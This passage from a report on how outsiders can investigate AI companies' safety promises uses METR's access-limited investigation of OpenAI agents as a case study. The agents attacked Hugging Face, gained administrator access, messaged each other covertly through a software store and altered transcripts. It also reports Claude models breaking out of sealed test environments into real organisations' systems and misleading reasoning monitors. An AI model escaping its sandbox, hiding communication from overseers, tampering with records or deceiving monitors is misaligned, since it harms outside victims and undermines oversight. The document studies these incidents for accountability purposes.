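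2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What were the main events, and in what order did they happen?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did that change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions closely resemble ones in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It was a fair question, and METR found that the test had contributed, but it was also the most likely of the seven to lead to an explanation other than the model.

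The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were. It also excluded three questions from METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July and gave reasons for both dates. It had said publicly that related activity went back to May and that agents continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not examine the earlier or later activity. The transcripts they read supported OpenAI's reason for the end date, but they could not confirm its reason for the start date.

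The access fell well short of METR's proposal on several points:

| What METR proposed | What the team had |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved and trying to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, but not of the model behind the other 95% or so |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts by the end, with no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
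| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, since the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises |

METR had also said a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner, and this one did. Its report came out on 26 August, less than a month after the work began. OpenAI said it had shut down and encrypted the main model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That explains why the team could not run the model in July, but not why OpenAI couldn't have made an exception for an investigation into what the model had done.

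METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, a benefit it valued at about $400,000. The team had three people and six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so it had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also controlled how fast the team could work by limiting how many tokens (fragments of words) the models could process each minute. At the team's request, OpenAI raised this limit from 40 million to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third.

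The original plan was for one two-day visit. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts it had selected itself. When the team asked for more, OpenAI supplied around 200 others and the full set of the agents' messages, which arrived late on the last day. METR told OpenAI in its first report that the team could not draw confident conclusions from this material. OpenAI invited the team back for 5 and 6 August.

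Between the two visits, METR sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data, but said it would go ahead without the data if it could clearly describe what was missing. OpenAI chose this option because compiling the data would take substantial extra time. After the second visit, METR warned that the transcripts probably held only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI checked this, agreed, and invited the team back for 15 and 16 August. This time it supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen with a simple search rule similar to one METR had outlined. METR could then check for itself that it had nearly all of the relevant agents.

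These return visits, which were not in the original plan, were the most valuable part of the arrangement. METR had no right to more data, but it could say publicly that the data were inadequate, which probably gave OpenAI a reason to improve them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from the outline of the terms. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the published one to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. The two sides tried to agree on a description of each important cut. METR states on the first page that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. If METR had lost an argument over an important passage, it could not have revealed the content, but it could have changed that statement.

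OpenAI also commented on drafts, and METR changed the drafts' structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR disclosed in a footnote that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers still cannot tell which sentences it softened.

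### What carries over to a promise

METR investigated an incident, and none of its seven questions was about whether OpenAI had kept a promise. Answers to all seven would not show whether the company had followed its Preparedness Framework. The exclusion of safeguards and repairs is a particular problem for checking commitments, because they are much of what companies promise in a safety framework.

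A redaction that looks harmless could matter more in a compliance review. OpenAI told METR that the main model was a research model not intended for the public, then removed some context about how it had trained and used the model. METR could describe the attack without publishing that context. But a framework may impose different duties depending on whether a company is testing a model or already using it for its own work, so the missing context could determine whether a duty applied.

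The witnesses would also be different. METR asked to speak to researchers who were investigating the incident and found them forthcoming, but those researchers were explaining what the agents had done and how OpenAI had assembled the data. An investigator checking whether a company kept a promise needs to interview the people who approved the release or turned down the request for computing power, who would be explaining their own decisions.

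Still, much of the arrangement would work for checking whether a company kept a promise. An investigator can ask for records under a search rule that both sides can read, such as one covering every message in the release channel between two dates. They can plan a second visit from the start, since the first set of documents usually shows what else to ask for. They can also insist on publishing the terms and a statement about redactions, as METR did.

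### The criticism

On 9 September 2026 Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI that relied on reporting by The New York Times. According to the letter, OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and provided data on only one week. METR's account partly supports this. OpenAI set the dates, but six of the seven questions resembled METR's own. The formal period was 18 days, but nearly all the transcripts the team read came from the last seven days.

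The letter also said that researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, made over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. METR's terms had ruled out asking whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, so its report was not evidence that the problem was limited to Hugging Face, and METR did not claim it was.

Fortune asked OpenAI similar questions in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It asked why the investigators had only six days, why they could not use the main model, and why they could not examine what the agents had done inside OpenAI's network or what happened after the company discovered the attack. It also asked why OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the agents' logs.

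Some readers of METR's report went further and said it should not be called independent, because OpenAI could remove what it considered confidential, supplied the computing power, and would decide whom to invite after the next incident. A few thought METR should have withdrawn once it learned how much had happened outside the period it was investigating. Others objected to METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack in which copies of the same model had taken part. METR accepted much of this last objection. It found that the model often favoured the agents whose transcripts it was reading, and could not rule out that the model had been misleading in places.

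In OpenAI's defence, it let outsiders into a live investigation and twice brought them back with more data after they criticised what they had been given. It shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts. If METR had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's own account, which came out on the same day as METR's findings and which METR had not seen beforehand. The findings METR published are unflattering to OpenAI, which makes it unlikely that the company controlled the conclusions.

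METR was probably right to accept the terms, but the same terms would be much worse for a compliance review. When an incident is already known, even a narrow investigation can add to what people know about it. A review of an old promise may begin before anyone knows whether something went wrong. If the company limits the investigator to seven days of its own choosing, the investigator will probably find no breach, and many readers will conclude that there was none.

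A company can also use an outside review to answer other people's questions. When Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI about its security incidents, the company replied on 31 August by referring him to several existing documents, including the assessment by METR and Redwood. In a response published by his office, Casar called the answer insufficient and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for. METR's terms had never covered some of what an outsider might want to know about OpenAI's security, so its report could not answer those questions.

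### Other reviews by agreement

In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the company's work. METR mainly assessed whether Anthropic had made a sound argument that the risk was low, so this was closer to an adequacy review than a compliance review. On many points METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith, and it thought its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

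An old promise raises the same difficulty, because a company that broke one has a motive to be less than frank about it. Investigators can guard against this by getting important answers in writing. Homewood and colleagues include "written representations" in their list of sources a reviewer can use. These are signed statements, usually by management, that certain things are true. Suppose a manager signs a statement that the biological tests ended on 4 June. The statement proves little by itself, but if a former employee later produces an email showing that they ended on 20 June, the investigator has found a false statement as well as a late test.

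The exact wording of such statements is therefore worth publishing, though companies may resist this. METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 relied in part on an "assurance checklist". Sato, answering a question on METR's behalf, said the published version left out some of the checklist's details and specific language, longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions. That may well be right, but outsiders can't check the assurances later without being able to read them.

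METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement when it reviewed OpenAI's safety testing of gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. An investigator can accept such an agreement for technical secrets, but if it also covers the findings, they could discover a broken commitment and be unable to report it. The investigator needs to secure an exception for findings before seeing any documents, because the company has no reason to grant one afterwards.

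METR persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to METR's announcement, reposted by Backlist as *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report.

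This probably made it easier to get four competitors to take part, but readers see only the evidence that each company approved. An unannounced withdrawal would also do more damage in a joint exercise than in an investigation of one company. If a fifth company could take part, receive a damaging private report and drop out without notice, the published findings would make the industry look better than it was. An agreement can prevent this by naming the participants at the start, so that anyone can see who is missing at the end.

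The law firm WilmerHale's review for OpenAI shows that investigators can have good access while the public learns little. The firm investigated the board's removal of Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and the events around it. OpenAI said when it announced the outcome in March 2024 that the firm had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. That is far more evidence about human decisions than METR's team had in 2026. But OpenAI published only a summary, which said that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security.

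That sentence concerned the directors' reasons for dismissing Altman, though people sometimes treat it as showing that OpenAI's safety practices were sound. The review did not set out to test whether the company had kept its voluntary commitments, and outsiders cannot check the summary against the interviews. Homewood and colleagues see an advantage in using law firms because legal privilege, which protects communications between lawyers and their clients, can keep sensitive findings confidential. This may help a board that wants candid advice, but it is a poor basis for an investigation that is supposed to inform the public.

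### Terms for testing an old promise

Suppose OpenAI agreed to an investigation of its July 2023 pledge on 20% of its compute, and offered a week in its offices, interviews with its safety leaders, and full records of its current spending on safety. The investigators might write a long and accurate report on how much OpenAI now does on safety without learning whether it had kept the pledge.

Under a useful agreement, the investigators would ask how much of the compute that OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023 has gone to superintelligence alignment, which the five senators did not ask in 2024. The period covered would have to start early enough to include the contracts for that compute. The investigators would ask for every quarterly allocation and every refused request from the alignment teams, so that nobody could choose a flattering quarter. They would also need a list of the projects that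 OpenAI counted as alignment.

OpenAI could reasonably object to publishing how many chips it had. The investigators could then check the absolute figures in its offices and publish only the percentage. If the company had secured 100 units of computing capacity and devoted 12 of them to alignment, they would publish 12%, which doesn't reveal how many chips it had. They would still need to list the projects that made up the 12%, at least in broad terms, so that readers could disagree with the classification.

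An investigator can't test whether a company kept a promise if the access agreement rules out questions about that promise or excludes the period when the company should have kept it. Nor can the investigator test this reliably if the company alone chooses the records and the investigator can't check what is missing. The public gains nothing if the company can suppress the finding. If the company insists on any of these terms, the investigator should be prepared to refuse the agreement, or else accept it and describe the result only as an account of the company's practices.

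An investigator can compromise more on other terms. A longer visit would allow more interviews, and an unpaid investigator would be easier to trust, but a paid one with two days and the right documents could still establish that a test took place after a launch. Access to the model matters even less for checking many promises about dates, reports and approvals, though it would help with a dispute about whether a test was demanding enough.

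The investigator should also agree with the company on what they can keep. METR's team began writing its first report while on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI sent the unfinished draft and some supporting material to the team's own accounts the next morning. That worked because the two sides were cooperating. In a dispute over a broken promise, an investigator without copies would have only notes and memory to rely on if the company challenged the finding or Congress later asked for testimony. A company may refuse to let sensitive documents leave the building, but it can agree to preserve them unchanged and give the investigator a dated list of the documents they read.

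## Old records: what survives, who holds copies and how to test them

An agreement to preserve documents protects only what still exists when the company signs it. By the time anyone asks whether the company kept a promise from 2023, it may have deleted much of the evidence for ordinary reasons. It helps to know which records could settle the question, how each kind tends to disappear, and who else may have a copy.

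### The records that matter and how companies lose them

| Record | What it could establish | How a company commonly loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation logs | Whether staff ran the promised test, on which version of the model, and when it ended | Staff delete bulky logs after writing a summary, or a repeat run overwrites the first one |
| Launch approvals | Who approved the release, and whether the test results had arrived by then | The company moves to a new ticketing system and brings over only the open tickets |
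| Compute accounts | How much computing power a team requested and received | Each quarter's allocation replaces the previous figure |
| Board minutes | Whether directors heard about a risk or approved an exception | The final minutes usually survive, but the notes and drafts behind them do not |
| Chat messages | What staff knew at the time, and informal decisions that nobody wrote up | Software deletes them automatically after a set period |
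| Policy drafts | How the company understood its own wording, and when that changed | Later edits overwrite them, or they disappear with the account of someone who left |

Most of these losses are routine. A retention schedule is a company's list of how long it keeps each kind of document, and software often enforces it. If a company deletes chat messages after 90 days and releases a model on 1 March, the last messages from before the launch will be gone by the end of May. An investigator who asks for them in September will be too late, even if everyone at the company wants to help.

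Routine deletion also skews the surviving record. Companies tend to keep board minutes and published reports for years, while chats and drafts may last only months. Suppose the minutes record that a model had completed its safety review, but the company has deleted the chat in which an engineer complained that the tests were still running. The remaining evidence will favour the company, even though nobody meant to hide anything.

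Switching systems can erase a whole archive in a day. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used Artifactory, a store from which they installed software, to leave each other messages. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July. Two days later, while dealing with the security hole, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory. OpenAI says this erased all the messages. The switch was a reasonable response to a security problem, but METR then saw no messages and only one transcript from the first ten days of the 18-day period it was investigating. For those days, METR had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing.

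### When a company has to keep its records

No general US law requires a private company to keep its internal records. Some statutes cover particular kinds, such as payroll records, but when the first companies signed the White House commitments in 2023, no federal statute required them to keep their safety test logs.

The duty to preserve records comes mainly from litigation. Once someone sues a company, or the company should reasonably expect a lawsuit, it has to keep whatever is relevant to the dispute. Its lawyers normally send staff a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting those records, and the company switches off auto-delete for the people involved.

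The penalties for failing to keep records are milder than many people assume. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a company did not take reasonable steps to keep electronic records and nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company, or decide the case against it, only after finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of them. Forgetting to change a 90-day deletion setting will often not be enough to show that intent.

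Government investigations can also create a duty to keep records. It is a federal crime to destroy records to obstruct a matter within a federal agency's authority, even if the investigation has not started.

A letter from a journalist or an academic usually has neither effect. The sender typically has no legal claim, because breaking a promise to the public does not by itself give each member of the public a right to sue. The letter therefore gives the company no reason to expect a lawsuit, and if nobody sues, no judge will ask what happened to the files. A letter from an investor or former employee with a plausible claim is more likely to create a duty, though only for records relevant to that claim. State officials, such as those who sent a preservation demand in 2026, can also be taken more seriously because they may be able to investigate or sue.

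The private letter is still worth sending. It should name particular records, such as the messages in one model's release channel between 1 May and 10 June, because a company can stop deleting messages from one channel much more easily than it can keep everything. If the company agrees in writing, it will have made a new promise far clearer than the old one.

The investigator can also ask for a hash of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If someone later changes even one character, the file will almost certainly produce a different code. A company can hand over hashes without revealing what the files contain, so it has little reason to refuse. Hashes make it much harder to alter a file unnoticed during a long negotiation over access, but they can't show that the file was accurate or complete to begin with.

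### Testing records that the company supplies

If a company hands over 5,000 messages about a launch and says there are no others, an investigator can check that claim against a second source that ought to refer to the same events.

METR did so at OpenAI. It had a copy of the message board and transcripts that each recorded one AI agent's actions and reasoning. Because some agent must have written each message, METR could pick messages at random and look for their authors in the transcripts.

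OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. In a random sample of 100 messages, METR identified 15 about the attack on Hugging Face but could match only three of them to a writer. A more detailed search by OpenAI matched six. OpenAI then repeated the test with around 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for matches that the search had missed, this suggested that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity, a gap METR could not have measured by reading the transcripts alone.

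The test went much better once METR had about 1,300 transcripts. It drew another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them. It matched six more to an agent, or to a script that an agent had written, and could not trace the last one. (The rows in METR's detailed breakdown add up to 101, so one of the counts is slightly off.) METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Because many of the transcripts had gaps or ended early, it estimated that the transcripts themselves contained a bit over 90% of that activity.

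The strength of such a test is easy to calculate. If a share *p* of the records is missing, the chance that 100 randomly chosen items all turn up is (1 − *p*)^100. To find the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

So if none of the 100 is missing, the investigator can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 3% of all the records are missing. With one missing, the limit rises to about 4.7%, which fits METR's claim about the agents. With seven missing, it is about 13%. METR's figure of a bit over 90% is therefore a best estimate, and the sample alone would not rule out a somewhat lower one. One cause of the gaps was that some of the isolated machines running the agents had reset to an earlier state and lost their recent activity. METR separately estimated this loss at 3–4%.

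All of this depends on drawing the sample from a source independent of the records being tested. If METR had drawn 100 of the 285 transcripts OpenAI supplied and checked for missing ones, it would have found none missing, even if the company had left some out. Likewise, checking a random selection from a folder of launch documents may reveal errors in them, but not whether someone removed a document beforehand.

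METR's two sources were only partly independent. They came from different systems, so comparing them was a good way to detect a poor selection of transcripts. But OpenAI supplied both, so the comparison would not have caught a company that removed an agent's transcript and all the agent's messages. It also could not find agents that never posted on the board.

For an old promise, an investigator might check the minutes of release meetings against calendar entries, or the evaluation logs against the job numbers that a computing cluster assigns to each run. A second source outside the company is even better.

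Even with a very good sampling result, the one document that matters could be missing. If a company removed five emails out of 10,000, a random sample of 100 from a complete outside list would have only about a 5% chance of including any of them. When a promise depends on a single decision, the investigator should check everything around that decision instead of sampling. A list of every meeting in the week before the launch might have only 20 entries, and the investigator can ask for the record of each one.

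METR also checked what OpenAI had filtered out. The copy of the board held about 20 million files and directories, but METR worked directly with only the 1.2 million whose names started with the marker agents used for messages. It went through the rest with an OpenAI researcher and confirmed that they did not look like deliberate communication. An investigator who receives the results of a keyword search can likewise ask to see a sample of what the search rejected.

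Dates need to be checked separately, since a log with no reliable date can't show that a test came before a launch. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. METR took the moments when an agent saw the real time, for example by asking the computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. To check this method, it hid known times and tried to predict them. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the largest error was about nine hours. METR also compared 20 of its times with exact ones from OpenAI. Old test logs often contain similar clues, and an error of a few minutes hardly matters when deciding whether a test ended before the release date.

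A complete and correctly dated set of records may still be inaccurate. METR found that AI agents had altered entries in at least 96 of its roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7%), although every alteration it found was a small test. An investigator can also ask who could have changed a record before the company copied it. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July and has said that agents had gained administrator access to the system running it by 19 July. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had made important changes to the board but could not rule it out.

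### When a company searches its own archive

A company can search far more of its archive than it would show an outsider. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 past runs of its own hacking tests for cases in which its model Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed off (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The search began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time it published its account on 30 July had not noticed the break-ins.

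Old evaluation logs can evidently survive, and a company with a strong reason to search them can do so quickly. A developer that can search so many runs in about a day will struggle to argue that finding the end date of one set of biological tests is too much work.

But the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that had also had internet access. Anthropic found the set in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic might not have noticed the gap if it had not been preparing records for an outside investigator.

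Anthropic (2026) then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Checking whether a search finds known cases is a sensible way to test it, but four cases are too few to show much. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5^4 ≈ 0.06). Anthropic also knew about all four before it ran the wider search, so they were an easier test than four unknown incidents would have been.

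Using AI to search old launch records adds another risk, because the system could be misled by an email in which someone confidently wrote that the tests were complete. Anthropic found a similar weakness when it tried out new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or reckless behaviour. The monitors would have missed the incident involving its model Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the target was simulated.

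Anthropic also reinterpreted the transcripts. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour, partly because Claude had repeatedly written that the systems it was attacking were simulated. After a longer analysis, it concluded that this reasoning was biased and that its claims about what Claude believed had been too strong. It published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could analyse it. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself, but this is a good reason to ask for the underlying records even when a company has published an honest summary.

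Anthropic was looking for break-ins, but an investigator could propose a similar search to check whether a company kept a commitment. For example, the investigator could ask the company to list every model it released in 2024, with the date its promised tests ended and the date of release. The company would do the search, and the investigator would choose some of the models and ask to see the original logs. The investigator should also ask which archives the search covered, because Anthropic's first search went wrong in its coverage of the archives.

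### Copies outside the company

Other organisations often hold records of the same events, and the company can't delete those. Cloud providers, for example, have contracts, bills and usage records. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider when OpenAI made its 20% pledge, so Microsoft's records could help establish how much compute OpenAI had secured by then. They would be less useful for showing which projects received it. But Microsoft has strong commercial reasons to keep a customer's affairs private, and an investigator without compulsory powers is unlikely to get the records unless OpenAI agrees.

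Outside evaluators may be more helpful. If a company promised external testing before release, the evaluator's emails will show when it received the model and when it returned the results. Some evaluators hold much more. Irregular, a firm that works with Anthropic on hacking tests, supplied the environments in which Claude broke into real systems and is conducting its own investigation. Confidentiality agreements may prevent an evaluator from sharing its results, but a company that is sure it kept its promise loses little by letting the evaluator confirm those two dates.

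People affected by an event can have records too. OpenAI claimed that the last meaningful attack took place on 13 July. The transcripts supported this, and Hugging Face had separately reported cutting off the agents' access that day. Three sources that agree are much more convincing than the company's statement alone, particularly when one of them comes from the victim.

Web archives can help date a company's public wording, but they hold no internal drafts or approvals. A page's absence from an archive is weak evidence that it was not online, because archives do not copy every page every day. Investigators should save their own dated copies of anything important as soon as they find it.

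### What Musk v. OpenAI made public

Even lawsuits that have little to do with safety can make internal records public. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company in 2024, claiming it had abandoned its original charitable purpose. During discovery, a stage of US lawsuits, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a court can enforce these demands. TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026) reports that thousands of pages of evidence became public before the trial. They included parts of depositions (recorded sworn interviews) with Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever, former chief technology officer Mira Murati and former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

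On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury in Oakland, California, found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, Fortune (2026) reported. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI had argued that it never promised to remain a nonprofit forever. The verdict did not settle whether it had made such a promise, and Bloomberg Law described the case as heading to appeal with its core claims untested.

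Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That summer, International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported that his company xAI had an appeal before the same court. That appeal is part of a separate case about trade secrets.

The evidence is still useful after the dismissal, because an investigator is not bound by the deadline for filing a lawsuit. Sworn testimony is also more reliable than an anonymous remark to a reporter. But the jury never had to decide whether the witnesses' accounts of OpenAI's conduct were true. The lawyers on both sides were looking for material about money, control and the company's nonprofit status, so the absence of a safety test from the exhibits is almost no evidence that the test never took place.

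Some of the testimony concerns safety. According to AI Directory, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviews models before release. When asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. TokenFeed reports that she checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's general counsel, and made sure the model went through the board anyway.

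Both websites are minor, so anyone relying on the details should read the deposition itself. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, a stronger source than either website, confirms that the court heard her recorded testimony and that she accused Altman of sometimes being deceptive with her and others.

According to Murati's testimony, a senior executive had to check for herself whether a safety review applied. This is not evidence that OpenAI broke its promise to test models before release. If she is right, the model got its review, and the White House commitments never mentioned this board. An investigator could ask OpenAI when the board received the model, when it finished its review and when the company released the model. OpenAI could refuse to hand over its lawyers' advice, which legal privilege probably protects, but it would be harder to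 justify withholding these dates.

Former directors and an employee also testified that they had raised concerns about OpenAI's safety processes, Courthouse News reported. Their evidence is more general, but it identifies people who may remember particular decisions. Sutskever confirmed in his testimony that he had put screenshots into a 52-page memo and sent it to the board's independent directors. A screenshot can outlast the original message, so an investigator who learns that a company has deleted its old chats should ask whether anyone attached them to a complaint, a report or board papers.

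## Departed staff: what they can say and what stops them

Documents can show when a test ended or who approved a release, but often not why. If an engineer objected in a corridor, or a manager decided over the phone not to wait for a result, the only evidence may be what those people remember. By the time anyone investigates, many of them have left. Both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, left within a year of the compute pledge.

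A company can tell its current staff to meet an investigator as part of their job, but it loses that authority when they leave. Some severance agreements include a promise to cooperate, but these promises usually cover lawsuits and government inquiries, and few would cover an interview with an academic. So a company is often telling the truth when it says it can't make former staff talk, and an investigator without compulsory powers can't make them talk either.

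The company can still remove the obstacles it created. An investigator should ask it for a written waiver that names the investigator and the subject. In the waiver, the company should promise not to sue anyone who answers the investigator's questions or interfere with their shares. Signing carries little risk for a company that kept its safety commitments.

### What can stop a former employee from talking

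Nearly everyone who works at a large AI company signs a confidentiality agreement on joining, and it normally still applies after they leave. These agreements tend to cover almost anything the company has not published, which could include the date staff finished a biological test. If a former employee reveals that date, the company can sue for damages or ask a court to forbid further disclosures. The company might struggle to prove that the disclosure cost it any money, but the former employee would still need to pay a lawyer. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement that would hide a crime, but breaking a voluntary commitment is usually not a crime.

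A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a present or former employer, and it can cover criticism that is true. A confidentiality agreement restricts revealing internal information, even if it criticises nobody. Saying "the managers didn't care about safety" could breach the first, while saying "the tests ended on 20 June" could breach the second. Someone who has signed both can safely say little about the company except praise. Former staff may therefore describe a company more favourably in public than they would if they could speak freely. Before an interview, the investigator should ask whether the witness is free to say which agreements they signed and, if so, which ones.

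Many staff also hold equity (shares or similar rights in the company), which vests once they have earned it. If the contract lets the company cancel vested equity, it can punish a former employee without going to court, and the employee has to sue to get it back. If someone holds $2 million of equity and thinks there is only a 5% chance of losing it by giving an interview, the interview would cost them $100,000 on average, and they would gain nothing from it.

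Trade-secret law applies even to people who signed nothing. It protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, if the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The design of an unreleased model would normally qualify. The date of an old safety test probably would not, since a competitor could do very little with it. An investigator can therefore avoid most trade secrets by asking about dates, approvals and who knew what. Investigators would also be wise to tell former staff not to bring company files, because taking them may have been unlawful and the company could use that to draw attention away from its safety commitments.

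### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had combined several of these pressures in the papers it gave to departing staff. The passage Willison (2024) quoted on 17 May describes confidentiality and non-disparagement terms that banned former employees for life from criticising OpenAI. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the terms after signing, could lose all their vested equity, likely worth millions of dollars. In two cases Vox examined, the company gave people seven days to decide.

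*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign the agreement and put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk. Refusals like his were especially important because the agreement was secret. Former employees who had signed could not safely explain their silence, so outsiders could easily have assumed they had no complaints.

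Sam Altman replied on 18 May that the provision on cancelling equity existed, but that OpenAI had never used it and he had not known about it (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). In the post, reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company.

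Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. He may not have read everything he signed, but his signature made his account harder to accept. OpenAI never cancelled anyone's shares, but the threat could still have kept people quiet.

OpenAI reversed its policy on 23 May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most former employees from their non-disparagement terms. OpenAI told them in a message that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. The release did not cover mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the former employee.

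A writer on the LessWrong forum pointed out in *openai fallout* that nobody had confirmed that every former employee received the message. Anyone who had not would still have been unable to say so. This was a guess, with no evidence that OpenAI had left out any particular person, but an investigator can easily check by asking each witness whether they received the message and still have a copy.

The confidentiality terms stayed in force because the release covered only criticism and equity. In June 2024, after the reversal, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", as Sayidali and colleagues recount. A former employee could now publicly say that OpenAI had neglected safety, but still took a legal risk by giving the date of the test that would prove it.

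### Which disclosures the law protects

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people, including former employees, immunity under US trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official. The disclosure must be solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Breaking a voluntary commitment is not automatically illegal, so a former employee may first need a lawyer's view on whether the company deceived its customers or investors. The immunity covers trade-secret claims, but it does not clearly prevent a company from suing over a confidentiality agreement.

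Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US investment law, deals with contracts more directly. It forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible violation of that law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to private companies as well as publicly traded ones. In July 2024 a group of whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had broken the rule. The rule would protect a former employee who told the SEC that a company had misled investors about its safety tests, but not one who told a journalist the same thing.

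California's SB 53, an AI-specific law that took effect in January 2026, protects whistleblowers who are "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who ran the biological tests would probably qualify, but someone in finance who kept the compute accounts probably would not. The definition does not mention former employees, so a person who has already left cannot safely rely on it for a new report. If a company dismissed a covered employee for making a report, that person would be in a stronger position, because they still worked there when they made it.

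SB 53 protects reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, or people inside the company who have authority over the employee or can investigate the problem. Sayidali and colleagues criticise its high threshold for safety warnings, which must concern a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law also protects reports that a developer has broken SB 53 itself, which may be more useful to someone with evidence about a recent safety framework. Neither protection covers a broken promise from 2023 unless it also created a danger on that scale.

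Most other state laws protect only reports of legal violations, but Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as an exception. Its labour law covers former employees and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, if the reports go to a supervisor or a public body.

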